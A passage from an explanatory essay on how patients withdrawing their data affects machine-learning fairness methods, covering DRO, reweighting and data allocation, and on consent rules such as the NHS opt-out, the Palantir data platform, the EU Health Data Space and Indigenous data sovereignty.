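The right rule depends on why people leave. Loan applicants, for example, may care more about being refused than about the lender's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give a general method for choosing a rule. Developers write down how each group's size depends on every factor that makes people join or leave, find the decision rules under which the sizes settle, and pick the ones that best preserve the groups' shares. Using the method requires a good model of why people leave, which hardly any organisation has. It also protects shares only in the long run,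 and in the simulations they drifted at first.

According to *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), a paper on services that match users with one another, giving people fair exposure helps to keep them only if exposure is what they stay for. In Palit and colleagues' lending simulator, an equal-opportunity rule required the lender to approve creditworthy men and women at the same rate. The lender soon met the rule, which then had no further effect. Men started out wealthier, so they applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. The proportion of women who received a loan in each period peaked at 5–7% and fell to 1.8%. Under a rule that penalised the wealth gap instead, the lender reached nearly everyone and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

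The rule that keeps people from withdrawing may also conflict with another rule the institution wants. When a condition is more common in one group than another, a model generally can't have equal error rates in both groups and also make a positive result equally reliable in both. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows that a model can do both if people change their behaviour in response to it. The institution can adjust the stakes, such as fines or benefits, until the behaviour is equally common in both groups, but the same decision may then have different consequences for each group. A hospital can't use this method for kidney disease, because incentives don't change whether someone has it.

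Some patients opt out because they fear that immigration officers will see their records, and no rule about errors fits them. DRO can still limit the damage to the model when they leave, even if the data are missing not at random. In the earlier example, opt-outs cut the disease rate among harbour patients in the data from 20% to 15%. The true mixture is at a distance of 0.02 from the one left in the data, so a modest radius covers it, and the developers don't need to know who left. This works only while some patients of each kind are still in the data, because reweighting can't restore a kind that is entirely missing.

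### Training for data that will shift

Fairness methods designed for fixed data can misbehave when the model changes the data. Jin and colleagues give an example in which a common penalty, the variance of losses between groups, means that the training loss no longer curves upwards everywhere. The proof that repeated retraining settles relies on that curvature, so the guarantee is lost. The paper proposes three replacements, all with a strength ρ that the developers choose:

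- If developers know the groups, they add ρ times the average of the groups' squared losses to the ordinary loss.
- If they don't, they add ρ times the average of each person's squared loss.
- They can also weight each group by its share × (1 + ρ × its loss in the previous round).

In the example with 70% of users at the value 1 and 30% at 0, the loss is 0.09 for the majority and 0.49 for the minority. With ρ = 1, the last method raises the minority's weight from 30% to 37%.

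Jin and colleagues prove that retraining with any of these methods converges if the data aren't too sensitive to the model. They also prove that in a simple two-group case, a larger ρ never widens the loss gap at the stable point. But a larger ρ makes the condition for convergence harder to meet. For squared loss with a maximum of 1, ordinary retraining is guaranteed to converge if the sensitivity is below a half. With ρ = 1, that limit falls to a third for the weighting method and a quarter for the penalties.

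In the same example, a penalty delays the minority's disappearance but doesn't prevent it. Under ordinary training, the gap between the groups' shares grows by a fifth each round. With ρ = 1, either penalty lowers that growth to about an eighth each round, and no value of ρ lowers it below about a fifteenth. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because the example has no newcomers and breaks the conditions of the proof. It suggests that developers should check whether a group's share has stopped falling, not only whether it is falling more slowly.

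The tests used invented data, credit records, and images of handwritten digits, and simulated reactions to the model in all three cases. Every method reduced unfairness. The weighting method did best on the invented data, and the penalty that needs no group labels did best on the credit records. Some runs on the digits were unstable because the neural network did not meet the conditions of the theorems.

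Jin and colleagues also argue that DRO itself can fail to settle, and give an example in which the estimate swings between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. The swing occurs only because the example fixes the worst mixture using the previous model's errors. If developers find the worst mixture for each candidate model, as the definition of DRO requires, the estimate is 0 in the first round and stays there. The example is therefore a reason to avoid basing strong weights on old errors. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) proves that, under standard conditions, repeated retraining with a newer variant of DRO reaches a stable model. This variant measures the distance between mixtures by how far probability has to move. It is meant to cope with limited data, however, and the proof does not specifically address small groups.

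### Choosing which records to collect

New records add information, which reweighting can't do. Collecting equal numbers from every group can be expensive and is often unnecessary, though developers often aim for it. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied a simplified model with four subgroups, formed by combining two outcomes with two values of another attribute. For each of 117,649 mixtures of training data, they calculated the best classifier's accuracy on a balanced population. The balanced mixture gave 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixtures, including some that were far from balanced, gave at least 91.8%.

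Pan and colleagues then worked out which change in the mixture would raise accuracy fastest. Their formula needs only the current mixture and an estimate of how easily the model can tell the outcomes and the attributes apart, so developers don't have to train a series of trial models. The fastest improvement often comes from adding a subgroup other than the scarcest. For the kidney model, the four subgroups would be harbour and other patients, with and without the disease. The most useful recruits might be healthy harbour patients whose blood results look alarming, and a campaign to recruit harbour patients of every kind would spend much of its money on records that barely improve the model. The formula assumes that the data follow bell curves, but in some experiments with images and text, the change it recommended also worked better than moving towards balance.

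Alloula and colleagues showed that a group's share of the training data often makes no difference to a model's accuracy for that group. They warn that institutions could use this finding to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups. They also warn that estimates from small samples may be wrong, and recommend consulting experts in the field before acting on them.

A hospital can recruit only people who are willing to join. If harbour patients have left, it may have to generate artificial records or borrow real ones from other hospitals. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive care, treats borrowing as a choice among combinations of sources and judges each combination by the model's accuracy for the group the hospital is trying to help. Ten possible sources give 1,024 combinations, too many for a hospital to try them all with a large model.

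### Outliers and missing group labels

DRO gives more weight to people with high losses, and some high losses come from bad data. Suppose a dataset has 89 ordinary records with a loss of 0.1, ten minority records with a loss of 0.5, and one garbled record with a loss of 5. With a radius of 9, the worst-case mixture gives 30% of the weight to the garbled record and 29% to the ten minority records together. If the garbled record were ordinary, the minority records would get all the weight.

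In *Contextures* (2025), accuracy on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, fluctuated during training under two forms of DRO but was stable under ordinary training. A DRO variant that discounts suspected outliers was more stable and more accurate. Discounting outliers is risky, though, because a patient from a tiny community can look like an error. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any method can both reject outliers and protect unknown groups. They also consider DRO unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the people it protects may not belong to groups that have historically faced discrimination.

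Other methods that look for hidden groups share this problem. The groups an algorithm discovers may not match the ones an auditor would check, and *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that a low loss for the worst group does not imply that a model meets other fairness standards. Protecting every conceivable group is not a solution either, because aiming for similar results across too many groups can seriously harm performance, according to the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025).

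Methods described as not needing group labels often use them anyway. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that all the methods it compares use group information to choose the final model, including those that train without it. Developers therefore need at least a small test set with reliable group labels. That set is harder to build when patients share their blood tests but not their ethnicity.

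### What holds up in recent comparisons

Results are best when developers know the groups. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports accuracy for the worst-served group on two standard tests. In one, the background of a photograph misleads the model about a bird's species. In the other, the model classifies celebrity faces.

| Method | Group labels needed | Retraining | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
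| Ordinary training | None | None | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Extra weight on examples that a first model got wrong | To choose the model | Whole model | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO (extra weight on the known group with the highest loss) | Throughout | Whole model | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Retraining on data balanced by group | In a held-out set | Last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The gains look very large, but the last three rows come from earlier work that used a larger network for the bird test. Retraining the last layer needs the least computation of these methods and does as well as the others. It appears to work because the held-out data is balanced, according to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), and average accuracy hardly changes.

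Robust training methods have a smaller advantage over ordinary training in fairer comparisons. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports that robust methods raised accuracy from 0.68–0.70 to 0.81–0.91 on two versions of the face test. On three versions of the bird test, their accuracy ranged from 0.149 below that of ordinary training to 0.001 above it.

Tan and colleagues compared 12 methods, including group DRO and last-layer retraining, on seven image datasets. Most did not reliably beat carefully tuned ordinary training. The optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers) and its learning rate affected fairness more than the depth of the network did. Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, was the most dependable improvement, and it narrowed gaps without lowering accuracy. However, as part of ordinary training,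 the researchers trained many models and kept the one that came closest to the best accuracy seen for each group. Few companies take this step, which again requires group labels.

Medical results are mixed too. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) found that most existing fairness methods considerably reduced accuracy on chest X-rays. One of them, which trains the model to hide a patient's age, cut the study's measure of unfairness between age groups from about 32% to 22%, but the gain disappeared when the researchers made the age differences in the data more extreme.

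Simple reweighting did much better on the records of people in treatment for opioid addiction. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tested models that predict who will drop out early. With ordinary training, the lowest false alarm rate among racial groups was about 54% of the highest. Reweighting the records by known race raised this ratio to 97% for the simplest model and to 88–91% for two more complex ones.

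Group DRO has also worked for fine-tuning large language models, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), it lowered the losses of most groups for a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers. A version that limits how much extra weight any group can get lowered them by a further 34% on average. The same paper proposed this version and reports the result for only one model family, but capping the weights is also a sensible precaution against garbled records.

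## Changing the terms on which data are given

Training methods can only use the records that people leave behind, but an institution can change the rules that decide whose records are available. The main options differ in what happens to people who do nothing and in who can refuse.

| Rule | If nobody acts | Who is likely to be missing | What happens to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Data stay out | People the invitation never reached, and those who refuse | Permission is clear, but the habit of not replying can look like distrust |
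| Opt-out | Data go in | People who object and know how to say so | Lasts until people learn of a use they had not heard about |
| No choice for some uses | Data go in | Nobody on paper, though some may avoid care or hide facts | Depends on who decides which uses are exempt |
| Choice by purpose or user | Depends on the default | Different people for each use | People can refuse one use without refusing all, if they understand the options |
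| Community control | Data stay out until the community agrees | The whole community, for any project it rejects | Rests on the community's own institutions |

### Defaults, exemptions and menus

Opt-in consent can include most people, although it didn't in the Australian vaccination trial. The UK Cystic Fibrosis Registry relies on consent and has data on over 99% of the country's patients, according to the House of Lords Library (2026). These patients probably see the same specialist teams for years and have an obvious stake in the research, unlike most people invited to a general biobank.

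Removing the opt-out keeps records complete only if people keep using the service and telling staff the truth. Suppose the hospital network abolished its opt-out after 5,000 harbour patients had used it, and one in ten of them stopped coming to the clinics. The developers would regain the records of 4,500 people, but the other 500 would lose their care. Nobody has measured the real proportion, but participants in the Teesside study said they would stay away if their records might reach benefits officials.

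The consultation NHS England published in 2025 tested how far the public would accept data use without an opt-out. Besides the 72 people from marginalised groups, 106 members of the public completed 18 hours of discussion. Of these, 77% thought planning was an acceptable use of data, and the group recommended ending the opt-out for planning but keeping one for research. About a quarter saw a strong case for having no opt-out at all, arguing that people who get free care owe something in return. The marginalised participants started out more sceptical. Some accepted the change for planning if safeguards were in place, but others wanted to keep the opt-out because restricting access was their protection against misuse. A majority decision could therefore remove a protection that matters mostly to a minority.

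More specific choices might keep data that an all-or-nothing setting loses. A patient in England who distrusts one technology company can register a national opt-out, but that also removes the patient's records from most cancer research. Participants wanted a single choice for most people, with a more detailed menu for those who want it. The menu still needs testing, and developers would have to check for consent bias separately for each use. People would also need to be able to tell the categories apart, and participants found planning and research hard to separate. In February 2026, lay advisers told the health department that it had to define both terms precisely before it could write a policy, according to NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026).

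### Why the English opt-out does not reach the Palantir platform

The Federated Data Platform is a layer of software over the records NHS organisations already hold. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that each participating hospital trust controls the data in its own version. NHS England runs a national version, and local organisations remove names and NHS numbers before sharing data with it.

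The National Data Opt-out applies only to confidential, identifiable information used for something other than the patient's own care. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told Parliament that the opt-out did not currently apply to products on the platform, mostly because staff used them for direct care. If a product's purpose changed, the organisation in charge of the data would have to apply the opt-out. Officials have also said that whether the opt-out covers pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, depends on guidance from the data protection regulator.

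There is a good reason to exempt direct care from the opt-out, since patients whose data were missing from the software that schedules operations might wait longer for one. But NHS organisations decide which products count as care, and the same tool can book an operating theatre and produce figures for planners. medConfidential's *Health Bill* (2026) proposes an amendment that would put the opt-out into statute and block any use that is not "solely" for an exempt purpose. The opt-out would then apply to tools with mixed purposes, but this could also force hospitals to maintain separate versions of them.

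Patients who want to keep their records off the platform have to use a different right. Under Article 21 of the UK's data protection law, an organisation must stop using a person's data on request unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue. Stanciuc reports that the campaign group 38 Degrees coordinated 44,000 objections under this right, asking the NHS to pause its use of the data while it considers them. Since each trust controls its own version of the platform, an objection to NHS England may not determine what a hospital does. NHS England responded that suppliers can't use the data for their own purposes. Palantir said it acts only on the NHS's instructions and that the data stay in the UK.

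Campaigners were right that some contractors' staff could see identifiable NHS records. NHS England's privacy assessment had stated that only NHS staff with a legitimate need would see them, but after press reports in 2026 NHS England confirmed that the contractors' staff also had access. The National Data Guardian (2026), an independent adviser on health data with no power to investigate or enforce, had reviewed the assessment without knowing this. NHS England apologised for the error and maintained that the access was technically necessary, which the Guardian could not verify. Patients could not have found out from the official account who had access, though the episode doesn't show that anyone misused a record.

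### The single patient record

The Health Bill would let ministers create a single patient record, connecting the records that GPs, hospitals and social care services hold. *The Single Patient Record*, a guide by the law firm Hill Dickinson, explains that the bill leaves the details to later regulations, which both Houses of Parliament would have to approve. Those regulations could allow fines for organisations that fail to share data, and could set aside the duty of confidentiality for uses that follow the rules.

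Ministers argue that staff need the full record to treat people safely, and that local differences and excessive caution now get in the way. The public seems to agree with the aim, and in polling collected by Understanding Patient Data (2026), 61% of people assumed such a record already existed. Clinicians could start using the record for maternity and frailty care in 2027.

Researchers want faster access to linked data, but they face delays, fragmented systems and data controllers who are reluctant to share. The government plans to launch the first parts of a Health Data Research Service by the end of 2026 to give them a single point of access. Clause 47 of the bill, as it stood in the summer, would let researchers use the patient record where existing law already allows it. *The Single Patient Record* (2026), a briefing by Understanding Patient Data and two charity associations, supports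 research uses that clearly benefit the public. It asks Parliament to set firm limits, including a ban on using identifiable data for marketing or insurance without consent.

Campaigners reply that a minister can change what existing law allows. medConfidential (2026) cites GP data that the NHS collected only for the pandemic, which Wes Streeting, then health secretary, opened to other research in February 2026. The example is a fair warning about official promises, though the legal directions concern research to which participants have consented, such as UK Biobank. Some doctors share the wider worry, including Ali (2026), a trainee GP, who objects in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* to control of the records moving from clinicians to politicians.

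The argument also applies to AI. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), Health Data Research UK's model, trained on the pandemic data, has been on hold since officials found a breach of the rules. The campaign group wants researchers to leave out anyone who has refused, and to take findings out of the secure system but leave the model inside, because a large model may contain traces of patients' data. The researchers call the data de-identified, and an opt-out limited to identifiable records may not cover them. medConfidential replies that they are still personal data.

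In December 2026 the bill had not become law. Its second reading in the Lords was scheduled for 13 October, and on 1 December PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) was still discussing what Parliament should write into it. In May ministers had not decided whether patients could opt out of the single patient record for their own care, although patients can opt out of the Summary Care Record, a shorter national record used in emergencies. The health department was still reviewing the National Data Opt-out in July.

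### The European right to opt out

The EU's European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make the data available for approved secondary uses, including research, policymaking and the training of AI systems. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. Article 71 gives people the right to opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and to reverse the decision later.

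The right has two limits. An opt-out doesn't affect permits that authorities have already issued, so a developer with a permit can carry on using the records it covers. And a member state may pass a law that lets some applicants use the data despite the opt-out, under these conditions:

- The applicant is a public body with a public health role, or someone carrying out public health tasks or acting for a public authority.
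- The purpose is public health, policymaking, official statistics or research that serves an important public interest.
- The applicant can't get the data by other means in a timely and effective way, and has justified the request.

The national law must also protect people's rights. A company developing a product for itself could not use the exception, but one working on a government's behalf might.

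This approach preserves more data for public research than an absolute right to refuse would. It also gives the weakest protection to the people most afraid of the state, since public bodies are the ones that can override a refusal. The regulation bans some uses outright, including decisions that harm people and changes to their insurance terms, but this will reassure undocumented migrants only if they believe the bans will be followed.

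### Communities that control their own data

All these rules treat data as belonging to individuals. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that an Indigenous people should govern data about its members, land and culture, no matter who collects the data. Its advocates point first to harms that individual consent failed to prevent.

The Havasupai, a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood samples to Arizona State University researchers from 1990, hoping to learn why so many of them had diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origin in the canyon. The consent form referred broadly to behavioural and medical disorders, and the lead geneticist defended the work. A tribal member learned about the other studies in 2003, and the tribe banned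 the university's staff from the reservation. In 2010 the university paid 41 members a total of $700,000 and returned the blood.

An opt-out would have been little use to people who did not know about the studies. One person's consent also could not have covered the findings on migration, which concerned the whole tribe. Community control addresses both problems by making researchers answer to an institution that can follow the data over time.

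The Navajo Nation, in the American south-west, stopped genetic research on its land in 2002, before it had its own rules for handling the samples. As a result, genetic models have fewer Navajo records to train on. The Nation was deciding who should hold power over the data, so a better invitation letter would not have addressed its concern.

Community control has its own difficulties. A tribal government may refuse a study that some members want to join, or accept one that others fear. It also can't easily govern members who enrol in studies elsewhere. In the United States, the NIH's All of Us programme recruited Native people individually, and tribal leaders objected that it had not consulted them. The NIH then withheld those participants' data while it consulted the tribes.

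Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has gone further and trained models itself. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to read phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build a speech recogniser and later reported 92% accuracy. Its licence requires outside users to respect Māori interests. The speakers could see who would benefit. A community without engineers or an archive of broadcasts would find this much harder to do, and the licence can't protect speech already on the web. OpenAI trained its Whisper recogniser partly on Māori audio, and Te Hiku's staff criticised the company for it.

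### Refusal as leverage

If an institution needs a group's data, the group can demand something in return. Data & Society's *Black Health and Data Expertise* argues that studying Black Americans' "mistrust" puts the burden of repair on them. It draws on the scholar Yolanda Wilson, who sees asking hard questions of medicine as a justified response to a history of abuse. On this view, a biobank should ask whether it deserves a group's trust before asking how to restore that trust.

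A small group that withdraws its data may hurt mainly itself. If a group making up 4% of a dataset leaves, and each record is equally useful for every patient, the square-root rule implies that the model's avoidable error rises by about 2% for everybody else. The group itself could fare far worse if the model needs information found only in its records. If 40% of all patients left, about the share who have told pollsters they would opt out, avoidable error would rise by 29%, which a developer would find much harder to ignore.

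An excluded group's leverage depends on having allies or holding data that nobody can replace. The Havasupai samples were valuable to geneticists because the tribe was small, isolated and unusually prone to diabetes. A refusal can also succeed through public embarrassment, legal action or political pressure, even if it doesn't damage a model.

The English campaign tests the political route. The extra 60,000 opt-outs of 2026 barely changed the data, but The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* (2026) reports that the minister, James Frith, told MPs the government's health plan might not deliver its benefits if patients stopped sharing data. In October the National Data Guardian advised him to give public trust substantial weight when judging suppliers, but she did not recommend ending the contract (*NDG advises minister on public and professional trust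 in the FDP*, 2026).

On 16 November Frith announced that Palantir's contract would run until March 2029, two years beyond its break point. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS should avoid depending on one technology. The search for a successor will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months, so it will run past the end of the contract if it starts after September. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

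Campaigners disagree about how much they won. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) credits public scrutiny for a government "climbdown" and includes the opt-outs in its account of the pressure. Hegarty's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026), written for the legal campaign group Foxglove, stresses that ministers chose to keep Palantir for two more years when they could have ended the deal. Two parliamentary committees had also called for an end to the contract, and hospitals had complained about the software, so nobody can isolate the effect of the opt-outs. The legal objections addressed the platform more directly, because the opt-outs did not cover it.

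### Whether people come back

There is little evidence that better terms bring people back after they have withdrawn. The best test in England is what happened after the government suspended its 2021 plan to collect GP records. Many of the people who opted out that June could have returned if the plan had been their only objection, but the national opt-out rate rose slightly. New objectors and the processing backlog could hide some returns, but a large return is very unlikely.

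That may be partly because returning takes effort and many people don't know their own status. Pausing one plan may also not repair a general loss of confidence.

Changing the terms before people leave has shown more promise. In 2019 the Navajo Nation and the NIH agreed on terms for sharing data from a Navajo study of mothers and children with a national research programme on child health. The tribe kept a say over how researchers used the data, and its moratorium on genetic research remained in place. This is good evidence that a government that had refused one kind of research would accept another on terms it had negotiated, but it doesn't show how many families would have refused without those terms. Participants in the English consultation also became more comfortable as they learned about safeguards, but they had 18 hours to learn about them, and security did not reassure many of the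 marginalised participants.

After UK Biobank volunteers' data appeared for sale in April 2026, only small numbers withdrew. Understanding Patient Data suggests that open explanations help organisations keep support, but says the reason for the muted reaction isn't clear. Biobank's participants had volunteered, so they were probably more trusting than most people.

The end of Palantir's contract will offer a cleaner test. If Palantir was the reason for the opt-outs of 2026, some of those patients should opt back in after it leaves, although many may not hear that it has gone. The consultation recommended reminding everyone of their opt-out status from time to time. NHS England could send these reminders in random order, include an easy way to change that status, and count how many people in each ethnic group opt back in and how many opt out. It would also have to fund the reminders, since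 local budgets already limit how many texts GP surgeries can send.
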